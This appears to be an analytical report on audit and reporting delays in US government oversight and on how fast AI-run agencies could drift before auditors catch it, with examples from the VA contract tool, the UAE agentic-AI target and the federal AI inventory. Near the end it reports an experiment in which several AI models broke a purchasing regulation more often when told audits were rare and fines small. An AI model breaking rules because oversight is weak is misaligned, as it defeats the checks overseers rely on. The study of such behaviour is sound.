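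Even after the doubling, the average report was published within the legal limit of about 120 days. The government shutdown could explain up to 43 of the 53 extra days, since it began the day after the reporting period ended and lasted 43 days. As the Partnership for Public Service acknowledges, publication times returned to normal for the next set of reports, with some exceptions. Health and Human Services took 101 days, and Homeland Security had not released its report by mid-August, after taking nine months over the previous one. Homeland Security's inspector general had been through three funding lapses that year and blamed the shutdowns for the earlier delay.

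The departments' inspectors general issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than in an average half-year from 2020 to 2024. Eleven departments published fewer audits and two published more. The Education Department's inspector general had the largest drop, at 66%.

These figures give every report equal weight, whether it reviews one clinic or a whole department. The Partnership sees little reason to think the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports. However, the shutdown took up 43 of the 182 days in that half-year, or 24%. If it stopped most audit work, it could explain a 15% drop by itself. Figures for a half-year without a shutdown would be a better test.

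The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a lasting change. On 31 May 2026, the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The three offices with the deepest cuts, at Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, between 54% and 59%. An office can drop investigations more freely than audits required by law. The president also dismissed 11 of the 13 Cabinet inspectors general, which makes it hard to separate the effect of fewer staff from that of new leadership.

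A smaller audit staff would mainly lengthen the time between audits. If inspectors general kept producing 15% fewer audits and spread the reduction evenly, auditors who used to visit an office every 24 months would visit about every 28. The benefits office's payslip rule could then last about four months longer before anyone checked it.

GAO is shrinking too. It had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, has funding for 3,353 in fiscal 2026, and asked for 3,210 in fiscal 2027, which would be a drop of about 10% in two years. GAO also expected 36% of its senior executives to be eligible for retirement by the end of fiscal 2026.

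GAO reported 1,296 improvements in government operations in fiscal 2026, compared with 1,295 the year before. But many of those improvements come from recommendations that are several years old, so a loss of auditors today might not affect the count until near the end of the decade.

### Who will lead GAO?

In late 2026, Congress was also disputing who should run GAO. The Comptroller General, who heads the agency, serves a single 15-year term. Gene Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting head since. On 16 November 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at OMB. Republicans hope to confirm him before they lose control of the Senate in January.

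Opponents object to how the White House chose him. By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three people to the president. This time the commission held no formal meetings, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Instead, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee handling the nomination, asked for names by email at very short notice. Dodaro and another former Comptroller General, David Walker, argue that the law requires the commission to draw up its list together (FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*).

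They also doubt his independence. GAO has repeatedly found that OMB withheld money unlawfully, and has opened 39 inquiries into such cases during this administration. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, told Ueland that OMB had refused to cooperate with GAO audits while he worked there, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. More than 20 former inspectors general signed a letter against his confirmation, and 540 former GAO employees signed another criticising the process.

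Ueland's supporters reply that the president has the legal power to appoint him. The statute does not expressly require a unanimous or bipartisan list, and the commission's six Republicans sent the White House three names, including Ueland's, according to RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), which cites Roll Call. Ueland has more than two decades of experience in Congress and the executive branch, and he promised senators that he would be nobody's "lackey".

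Some Republicans are less comfortable with the nomination. Senator James Lankford called Ueland a great candidate and thought the White House had followed the letter of the law, but was not sure it had followed the spirit. Senator Lisa Murkowski said she had no problem with Ueland personally but objected to Congress ignoring its own selection law, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*. Senator John Curtis had doubts at first, but Ueland has since persuaded him that he will protect GAO's independence (Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026)).

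The committee approved Ueland's nomination 8 to 7 on 1 December and sent it to the full Senate, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, is keeping Ueland out of a planned group vote on several nominees, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*. So Ueland would need a separate vote.

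A new Comptroller General could not easily change which programmes GAO audits, because Congress orders nearly all of the work. He would have more influence over what happens when an agency resists. For example, only GAO can sue when the executive branch withholds money in breach of the Impoundment Control Act. The former employees also warn in their letter that if one party sees GAO's leadership as partisan, it will find even strong evidence easy to dismiss. That could lengthen the correction delay even if the audits took no longer. Senator Paul already blames Congress, saying that waste and fraud grew under Dodaro because Congress did not act on GAO's recommendations.

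### Faster ways to raise an alarm

Auditors can report some findings before the final report. If a problem cannot wait, an inspector general can issue a management alert, a short report that usually covers one problem and asks the agency to deal with it at once. The inspector general for Veterans Affairs also publishes preliminary memoranda, which give early results during a review.

For particularly serious or flagrant problems, the law provides for a "seven-day letter." The inspector general reports the problem to the agency head immediately, and the head must send the report to Congress within seven days, with any comments. Inspectors general rarely use this procedure. They usually rely on ordinary reports or on the agency's willingness to act on an informal warning.

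Suppose the benefits office's auditors noticed the payslip refusals in February of year 3 and sent an alert in March. The department head would learn of the rule nine months before the report came out. If the correction still took six months, caseworkers would be asking for missing payslips again by September of year 3. Applicants would have faced the wrong test for 30 months instead of 39.

Some agencies fix a problem after a simple message, before the audit report is published. Between September 2025 and February 2026, GAO's auditors posed as members of the public and told 23 agencies about faults that made their websites or other technology hard for disabled people to use. By May, six months before the report came out, 14 of the agencies had fixed the problem and nine had not, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them*. However,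 a fault on a web page is easier to fix than most problems auditors find.

Early warnings are more likely to be wrong, because auditors send them before they have finished checking. An auditor who had read only a few refused files might not know that the department head had lawfully ordered the payslip rule. If the office dropped the rule because of the alert, it would be disobeying that order. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking the department head who authorised the rule before sending the alert.

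These channels shorten only the reporting delay. In the benefits office, nobody could have sent an alert until the auditors opened the refused files, and by then the payslip rule was 23 months old.

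## How fast can an agency run by AI change the way it works?

How fast an AI-run agency can change depends on which part of its operation is changing. An employee can rewrite an AI model's instructions in minutes, but a new contract takes months and a new statute usually takes years. In the 23 months before auditors opened the benefits office's refused files, an AI-run office could have changed its rules dozens of times.

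### Five kinds of change

The times in the table are rough estimates for an agency that already has an AI system in use.

| What changes | Example in the benefits office | Time | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The software refuses applications without a payslip instead of asking for one | Minutes | Anyone with permission to edit them |
| Permissions and routing of cases | The software sends out refusals without a caseworker's approval | Hours to days | A manager and the technical staff |
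| Model version | The supplier replaces the model with a newer one | Weeks | The supplier, and sometimes the agency |
| Contract | The office buys a different system | Months, sometimes two years | Contracting, legal and security officials |
| Statute | Congress changes the income limit | Years | Congress and the president |

Instructions are text, usually in ordinary English, that a model receives along with each case. Once an employee saved the new payslip rule, the software would apply it to every application from then on, whereas a few human caseworkers might keep asking for payslips out of habit.

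Permissions determine what the software can do by itself, such as look up a wage record or stop a payment, and routing determines which cases go to a person. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 applications a week, and the software passes a case to a caseworker whenever its confidence score is below 90%. If 300 applications score below 90% and 50 score below 60%, lowering the threshold to 60% would let the software decide 250 more cases a week without a caseworker. Changing the threshold takes seconds, but a careful office would spend a few days testing the effect.

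Employees could change the instructions every week for how the statute is applied, while the statute itself stayed the same for years. An outsider who read only the statute would think nothing had changed.

A new contract is the only change an agency can make on its own that is likely to show up clearly in its budget. Editing instructions takes a few minutes of staff time, and changing the routing can leave spending unchanged, as it did in the invented office that moved its caseworkers to the telephones. A new model version may come with the existing subscription, but software spending will rise if the agency pays by use and the new version costs more.

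### When the supplier changes the system

An agency does not always decide when its software changes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies and found that officials often buy AI as an ongoing service, like a subscription. Developers continually update what they sell. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot GSA had not asked for.

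GAO points out that agencies can get upgrades faster when suppliers take the lead. But if the contract has no terms written for AI, the agency faces a higher risk of unexpected costs and of the system becoming less reliable over time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) accepted a similar trade-off when it bought a tool that helps draft disaster plans. Officials used an existing contract because they would have missed their deadlines with a new one, but the existing terms did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase.

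AI models change quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of seven weeks between changes. At that pace, the lead would change about 11 times in the 18 months between the start of planning for a budget and the start of the fiscal year it covers.

An agency's software does not necessarily change every seven weeks, because agencies often stay with an older model for a long time. A new leading model may also handle routine paperwork the same way as the one it overtook. GSA runs leading models through the same tests to see whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. But there is no standard test for whether a new version will refuse more of the benefits office's applicants. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told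 GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.

Political leaders can also order a change of model. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the AI company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Anthropic's Claude appeared 25 times in the government's list of AI uses, mostly at the State Department and at Health and Human Services. Those agencies had to replace Claude or stop using AI for those tasks, and a different model may handle some cases differently even with the same instructions.

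GAO's review also shows how quickly an audit of AI can go out of date. The review ran for 18 months, from October 2024 to April 2026. By February 2026, FEMA had retired two of the 13 systems, including the tool for drafting disaster plans.

### A contract review at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 90,000 contracts. On 17 March Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. The next day, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, he finished the first version of an AI tool for sorting contracts, using AI to write some of the code. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the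 VA could cancel them.

The tool first extracted basic details from each contract, such as its number and value, and then judged whether the VA needed the work. In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. It gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases.

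Lavingia had told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but had not explained what a hospital needs to provide it. The tool flagged internet service for VA offices. ProPublica analysed the instructions and found that the tool had also flagged maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, after failing to extract any details from that contract.

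Lavingia thinks he added one passage to the instructions because a colleague at DOGE complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. The model was much harder to change than the instructions. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

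VA officials have said they cancelled nearly 600 contracts, but the tool cannot have prompted most of those cancellations. In late February 2025, before Lavingia arrived, the department announced about 875 cancellations. It halted them a day later because of public concern, and by early March it had cut the list to 585, according to Military Times' *After review, VA scales back plans for contract cancellations* (2025). ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Nobody outside the department knows how many other cancellations the tool influenced.

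The VA says its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. Lavingia also said that no contract ended without human review and that VA staff corrected the tool's errors. In the earlier round, the employees responsible for a contract could stop its cancellation if they thought it would harm veterans, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025).

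Some employees described a much weaker review to ProPublica, saying they could not see who made the final decisions. Before the tool existed, one employee had only a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited these justifications to 255 characters. A review under those conditions could easily miss the kind of mistake the tool made with the ceiling lifts. The VA has not released enough information for outsiders to check how careful the later reviews were.

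The department's first list shows that an agency can change course within a week without this kind of tool, if its leaders are determined enough. The tool let one engineer produce draft judgements on thousands of contracts in about a week, more than the staff could have read in that time, but people still had to turn the tool's list into cancellations.

Lavingia published a version of the tool's code in late March 2025, so anyone could read its instructions unusually soon, within about two weeks of their creation. Some VA contractors did, hoping to protect their contracts. An official's private reasons for cancelling a contract are rarely that easy to inspect. But Congress struggled to find out what the department had done. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King said that the VA had never provided a complete and accurate list of its cancellations, and that a list it shared in May was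 full of errors. They asked the department's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported.

### The Emirates' two-year target

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its government sectors, services and operations would move within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The government intends these systems to make and execute decisions autonomously, and it will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

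Some steps followed quickly. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert, told each ministry to form a team, and ordered training for 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The government launched its first four AI agents the same month, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Judging by the descriptions in The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), they mostly help employees do their jobs. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for staff who are talking to the public.

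In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each set a higher target of 75% for their own work. The ministry plans to reach it in four stages, from a readiness assessment to a full rollout, with pilots in between (Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*).

Other steps took longer. The project's strategy and policy work began only in August, with a workshop for more than 100 officials (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026)). On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy, a shared platform called FedAI for building and running agents, and a new section of the government's financial policies on buying AI. WAM, the official news agency, reports that an assistant called Mira, which will let people request services in their own words, should be available from March 2027 (*UAE Cabinet,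 chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026)). The first 17 partners joined FedAI two days after the Cabinet meeting (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap* (2026)).

By then, seven of the 24 months had passed. The government's announcements list approvals, launches and targets, but not the share of services that AI agents already handle.

Whether the Emirates can meet the 50% target depends partly on what counts as conversion. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists. He expects problems of trust and accountability to limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC thinks the country already has most of the computing capacity it needs,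 but says redesigning policies and procedures across a federal government takes several years.

A benefits office where software summarises applications and caseworkers decide them could meet the broader definition. It would not be AI-run, because a new instruction to the software would not by itself change who got a benefit.

### What the federal inventory counts

US federal law requires most agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. The consolidated inventory for 2025, which OMB last updated on 14 April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Government Executive reports an increase of 105% over the 1,757 uses reported for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%, which is consistent with another reported total for 2024, 2,133. The lower total probably comes from the list OMB published in December 2024, and the higher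 one from a later version.

Even the smaller increase overstates how much agencies expanded their use of AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the overall growth from 2,133. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to report research and development uses it previously left out, and had not greatly changed its actual use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

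The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other national security uses, and most basic and applied research. According to Brookings, it does not cover AI that DOGE deployed either, so a reader could not have learned about the VA's contract tool from it.

Some agencies did not publish a required inventory. The Small Business Administration published none for 2021 to 2024, although it had at least one system in use that it should have reported. In 2024 it kept an internal list but did not release it. GAO blamed this partly on a lack of written procedures, and agency officials also cited staff turnover. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development, according to Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk.

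An inventory entry also gives little information about how a system behaves. A chatbot that drafts emails and a system that assesses benefit claims each count as one use. Some entries have no permanent identification number, which makes it hard to track a system from year to year. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation, the inventory lacks some of the information OMB requires about how the agency limits their risks.

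The inventory is also slow compared with the systems it describes. The shutdown pushed the agencies' deadline for 2025 from 2 December to 28 January 2026, and the consolidated list followed in April. If OMB follows the same timetable for 2026, a system introduced in February 2026 might not appear in the consolidated list until April 2027. OMB encourages agencies to update their own public lists more often, which would shorten the wait. But an agency could change the system's instructions daily during those 14 months without having to add a new entry.

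### What slows agencies down

The inventory also contains some of the best evidence that agencies are changing slowly. Of the uses whose stage of development is given, nearly 60% are pilots or have not yet reached the pilot stage. Agencies have retired about 9% of the uses they listed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the number of uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, grew from 32 to 282 at 11 agencies between 2023 and 2024, but 159 of the 282 were still being planned, purchased or developed.

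Buying a system is often the slowest step. Senior VA officials told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, with up to a year spent on approval. They said that at that pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation. An agency can avoid much of the delay by using an existing contract, and GSA has arranged government-wide deals with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But using an existing contract can leave the agency with less control over what the supplier does, as FEMA found.

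OMB requires an appropriate official to authorise an AI system before an agency puts it into operation. Privacy and other rules also apply. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies GAO asked said existing federal policy could hinder generative AI. Officials at four agencies said the technology was changing so fast that it was hard to write policies for it. Eric Ueland, the nominee to lead GAO, said in spring 2026, while he was an OMB official, that slow purchasing and security reviews often leave agencies with outdated technology.

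Brookings also points to outdated computer systems, a shortage of technical staff and a cautious culture. From the start of 2025 until the study was published in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Managers may also have no money to spare for experiments.

These obstacles sometimes protect the public. A security review can keep confidential records away from an unsafe system, and a long purchasing process gives an agency time to write requirements that it can hold a supplier to. But most of these obstacles apply before a system goes into use. After the benefits office had spent two years buying its software and had obtained every approval, an employee could change the payslip rule in minutes. Other safeguards continue after that. OMB tells agencies to monitor the performance of high-impact systems, and a court might treat some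 edits as changes to a legal rule.

The obstacles also have less effect on tools that employees can start using without a new purchase. Lavingia built the VA tool on a model that the department already had under contract. Ueland said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act gave at least 10,000 employees access to a major AI chatbot. Most of those employees probably use it for drafting and research, but an office can also start to rely on it for decisions without its managers noticing.

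### How close is an AI-run agency?

With today's technology, an office could let software make most of its routine decisions and could change the rules for them within a day. No federal agency is known to work that way. The VA tool, the best-documented case of fast change, produced a list for employees to review rather than final decisions.

Processing benefit claims is a more likely route to an AI-run operation than a one-off review of contracts. In a March 2025 email to DOGE, a senior VA official wrote that the department received more than 2 million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one. A small pilot had allowed the VA to process 3% of recent claims in less than 30 days. The official wanted to raise that share to 30%, and eventually to process all but the most complex claims within a few days. AI and other automation would provide part of the improvement.

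At 2 million claims a year, 3% is 60,000 claims and 30% is 600,000. Veterans would benefit greatly from faster decisions, and employees could still check them. But if software came to make most of those decisions, one mistaken instruction could affect more than 1,600 claims a day at the 30% level. That could lead to about 600,000 wrong decisions in a year, before an auditor on a two-year cycle had any reason to look.

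## When does a late record still catch drift in time?

An audit published years after the event can still be useful if the agency is still doing what the audit describes and someone can still undo it. Simple arithmetic shows when both conditions are likely to hold.

### The length of the loop

Let T be the audit interval, D the reporting delay and C the correction delay. Suppose that drift begins at a random moment and that the next audit detects it. The wait for that audit ranges from 0 to T and averages T/2, so the mean time from the start of the drift to its correction is T/2 + D + C.

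In the benefits office, T was 24 months, D was 10 and C was 6, which gives a mean of 28 months. The payslip rule lasted 39 months because it began just after an audit.

The table uses slower assumed values, D = 1.25 years and C = 1 year. D is the midpoint of the 12 to 18 months that a performance audit can take, although some of that time passes before the auditors examine anything. C is optimistic, since GAO's figures suggest agencies may need about three years to carry out half of its recommendations.

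| Audit interval | Mean age of the latest finding (D + T/2) | Greatest age (D + T) | Mean time to correction (T/2 + D + C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.75 years | 2.25 years | 2.75 years |
| 2 years | 2.25 years | 3.25 years | 3.25 years |
| 5 years | 3.75 years | 6.25 years | 4.75 years |

Auditing every year instead of every five years shortens the average delay by two years. But even daily audits would leave an average delay of about 2.25 years, because more frequent audits don't speed up the report or the response.

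The formula assumes that the next audit finds the drift, which depends on how thorough the audit is. An auditor who read only ten of the benefits office's refused files had about a 60% chance of missing the payslip rule. If every audit read only ten files, it would take two and a half audits on average to find the rule, and on a two-year cycle the mean wait would rise from one year to four. Reading a hundred files would nearly eliminate those extra three years, and would be worth it even if it added three months to the reporting delay.

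The formula also assumes that drift starts at a random moment. A manager who knows the audit schedule could hold off until the auditors have left, and the next audit would then be a whole interval away instead of half an interval on average.

### How old is the newest finding?

Engineers have a similar problem with sensors. A car that receives position reports from other cars needs to know how long ago the newest report it has received was created. Engineers call this the *age of information*. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser asked how often a source should send such updates in *Real-time status* (2012), and Yates traces the mathematical study of the subject to that work in *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018).

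The age of the latest audit finding increases by a day every day until a new report arrives, then drops to the age of that report, so its graph is a sawtooth. A finding is already D years old when it comes out and D + T years old just before the next report appears. The mean age is halfway between these, at D + T/2.

Yates and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, derive a general version that allows for irregular updates. The mean age is (E[YS] + E[Y²]/2) / E[Y], where Y is the time between updates, S is the delay of each update and E[ ] means an average. With a fixed interval T and a fixed delay D, this becomes (TD + T²/2) / T, which again equals D + T/2.

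Irregular audits raise the mean age. If the gaps between audits alternate between one year and three, the average gap is still two years, but the mean age is three months higher than with an audit every two years, because more of the time falls within the long gaps.

More frequent updates can also make information older. Yates and colleagues explain that a source that sends reports as fast as possible can create a queue that delays them. An audit office that started twice as many audits with the same staff could end up with a backlog like the Defense Contract Audit Agency's.

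An old finding can still be accurate, though. If the benefits office has worked the same way for six years, a six-year-old audit still describes it correctly. So outsiders also need to know how often the office changes.

### How findings go stale

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, studied the copies of web pages that a search engine keeps. The engine gets no notice when a page changes, so its copy may be out of date until it revisits the page. They assumed that changes happen independently and at random, at a steady average rate of r a year. The chance that a copy still matches the original after t years is then e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.

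For an audit, the "copy" is the set-up that the auditors examined, and each reconfiguration replaces it. The report comes out D years after the examination, so the chance that the set-up still exists at publication is e^(−rD). The last column gives the average of this chance over the two years from publication to the next report.

| Reconfigurations | Chance at publication (D = 1.25) | Average until the next report (T = 2) |
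|---|---|---|
| One in five years | 78% | 64% |
| One a year | 29% | 12% |
| Four a year | 0.7% | 0.08% |

An office staffed by people that rarely reorganises might be in the first row. An AI-run office could easily be in the third, because its instructions and models can change so fast. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal on audits of AI companies, similarly warns that a static report can become outdated within days or weeks, and recommends checking each claim about as often as the thing it describes changes.

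The formula can be too pessimistic. It counts every change as important, but many are not. If only one reconfiguration in twenty affects how the benefits office handles refusals, four reconfigurations a year amount to one relevant change every five years, and the chance rises from 0.7% to 78%. Changes may also come in groups, for example after an election. If the office makes its four changes together, once a year on average, the chance is 29%.

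A more serious problem is that the fault may outlast the set-up. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this with an invented investment fund that used AI models to decide whether to back a start-up and how much to invest. The models read the same pitch thousands of times, with different founder names and universities. The study covered four models in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service the study had used to access it. The fourth kept its name but gave significantly different results to identical prompts.

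Yet the models still favoured founders from elite universities, giving them more money in every test. The surviving model's preference had shrunk by about a fifth, and the successors of the other models had the same preference at different strengths. An auditor who reported in 2025 that such models favour elite graduates would still have been right in 2026, but wrong about how much. Facchini developed much of the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, and the study covers a single task, so other faults may be less persistent.

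The payslip rule would probably remain after a change of model too. If the office copied its instructions into a new system, the department head could still learn what to correct from an audit of the old one. If the rule came from the way one model happened to treat incomplete files, replacing that model might remove it, and the department head could waste months looking for a fault that no longer existed.

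Readers can still use a stale audit as history. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications about AI and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. It concludes that authors should separate what they measured from what they claim about the present, not that the findings were obsolete. If an audit finds that the office wrongly refused certain households in year 3, that finding stays true whatever the office does later, and the households could use it to claim missed payments. It doesn't show that the office still wrongly refuses households, since that may have changed before anyone read the audit.

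### The point of no return

A late audit can redirect an agency only if the correction comes before the point of no return, after which overseers are unable or unwilling to do what it takes to undo the change. Let P be the time from the start of the drift to that point. Since the drift may start just after an audit, an audit schedule guarantees correction in time only if T + D + C is less than P, where T is the time between audits, D is the delay before an audit's findings are reported, and C is the time needed to make the correction.

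Maintenance engineers use a similar rule. A loose bolt gives some warning before a structure collapses, and inspectors must find it early enough in that period to leave time for a repair. According to Gary West's article on Reliabilityweb, the usual advice is to inspect at intervals of half the warning period, but dangerous faults can need more frequent visits. In his example, a structure might collapse two years after the first bolt starts to loosen. If each inspection has a 90% chance of noticing the problem and the owner accepts a one in 100,000 chance of missing it, inspectors need to visit five times in those two years.

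The table applies the test to audits, again with D = 1.25 and C = 1. It shows the chance that correction comes in time if drift begins at a random moment and the next audit finds it. That chance is (P − D − C) / T, with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%.

| Time to the point of no return | Audit every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 years | 75% | 38% | 15% |
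| 4 years | 100% | 88% | 35% |
| 6 years | 100% | 100% | 75% |

If the point of no return comes within 2.25 years, no audit schedule can help, because reporting and correction alone take that long. The mean time to correction can also mislead, because individual cases vary around it. When P is four years and audits happen every five years, the mean is 4.75 years, but about a third of cases would still be corrected in time. With the same P and audits every two years, the mean is 3.25 years, but one case in eight would be corrected too late.

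Superficial audits do worse here as well. When P is four years, auditors have 1.75 years to find the drift. If they read only ten files per audit, they would need six audits, or about one every three and a half months, to bring the chance of missing the payslip rule below 5%. One audit of a hundred files during those 1.75 years would be enough.

Nobody knows P in advance, and overseers can sometimes extend it. A department head who reads the report and immediately stops further change has until the end of the correction delay to work out a full repair. The harm done by then may still be permanent. For example, an office that goes back to asking for payslips may not find every household it wrongly refused.

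### Four ways an agency can drift

Slow, steady drift is the easiest kind to catch with a late audit. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses one percentage point more of its applicants each year, and auditors can't distinguish this from ordinary error until it reaches three points. If they audit every two years, they would find it after four years on average. The office would correct it 2.25 years later, when the increase had passed six points. The audit would understate the problem but correctly show that wrongful refusals were rising, and the department head could still fix it.

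The payslip rule is an example of sudden, lasting drift. It would still be in force when the report came out, and one instruction could reverse it, so the office would pass the test. But the harm depends on how many people the rule affects while it lasts. If ten eligible households a week lost their benefit, about 1,700 would lose it over the 39 months.

Auditors may never notice sudden drift that ends before they arrive. Suppose the payslip rule lasted only three months. On a two-year cycle, there is a one in eight chance that the auditors would arrive while it was in force. If they arrived later, they could check older files, provided the office had kept them. But if one refusal in twenty during those months was based on the rule, a sample of a hundred refused files spread over two years would have only about a 47% chance of including at least one such case, and a single case would look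 like an error. This pattern could be common in an AI-run office, where a faulty model version might last only a few weeks. There would be no drift left to correct, but the office would still owe money to the affected households.

Drift is hardest to correct when it is slow and removes the means of reversing it. Suppose the department lets software take over more and more decisions and does not replace caseworkers who leave. If a fifth of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, half are gone after 3.1 years. Assume the department can no longer afford to return the work to caseworkers after that point. With an audit every two years, the chance of correction in time is 43%. If the department also needs an extra year to hire and train people, the chance falls to zero.

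Each audit might be clean, because the software could decide every case correctly for three years, and losing caseworkers isn't drift in itself if the department head has lawfully approved it. The loss becomes a problem if the software later departs from the law and nobody remains who can do the work without it. An auditor who only checked decisions against the statute would miss this, so auditors would also have to check whether the office could still do the work by hand. If the department head stopped the staff losses on the day the report came out, only the report's publication would have to meet the deadline, not the correction, and the chance of being in time would rise from 43% to 93%.

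### Can a late audit prevent drift?

Defenders of late audits can reply that this arithmetic leaves out the audits' main purpose, which is to deter officials from misbehaving. A supervisor who expects to have to explain the refused files in two years may never introduce the payslip rule. On this view, the prospect of an audit can prevent drift that nobody could have corrected in time.

A penalty can deter rule-breaking even if it comes years later. In the standard economic account, a person weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year would treat a penalty three years away as only 14% smaller than an immediate one. An official who plans to leave next year has less to fear, but a bad report can still damage a career elsewhere.

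The argument holds only if a record survives until the auditors come, the record leads to a person who has to answer for it, and whoever makes the decisions cares about that. All three conditions are often met in an office of people, though never perfectly. Any of them may fail in an AI-run operation.

Records could be better in an AI-run office. Software can store the instructions and model version behind every decision, whereas a caseworker may not remember why she refused an application two years ago. The models' written explanations may also reveal when they break rules. In an experiment reported in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 96% of more than 6,000 violations came with a written explanation that mentioned the rule.

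But somebody has to decide to keep the right records. Facchini did not store the name of the model that actually answered in September 2025, and later had to rely on the original code and the providers' bills. One provider's billing history no longer went back that far. An agency that does not plan for an audit could easily end up with even fewer records. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that, after unannounced changes, the documents can describe a different system from the one the public uses. And once a provider has retired a model, an auditor can't rerun an old application through it.

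Finding a responsible person can be even harder. If an employee typed the payslip rule into the instructions, a log could show who it was. But if a supplier's update caused the refusals, the supplier did not intend to change benefits policy, and the office did not know anything had changed. Facchini connects this to what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Human offices have the same problem, but the person who explains a decision there usually had some control over it.

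Whether the third premise holds depends on who makes the decisions. The supervisors of an AI-run office are people and may fear an audit as much as anyone, but the evidence is mixed on how the AI systems that handle the cases respond to penalties.

Okamoto and colleagues had twelve AI models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest of those charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest supplier without one. When the rule said only that certification was required, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but the other seven complied less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rate fell from 100% to 34%.

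Breaking the rule was the profitable choice, so in one sense those seven models behaved as the economic account predicts. Oddly, they had obeyed it when nobody mentioned a penalty. The researchers compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children later once there was a fine for lateness, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. A rare audit with a modest penalty could have the same effect on some models. The experiment used a single simulated purchase, and companies can download and run most of the models themselves, so other systems may behave differently.

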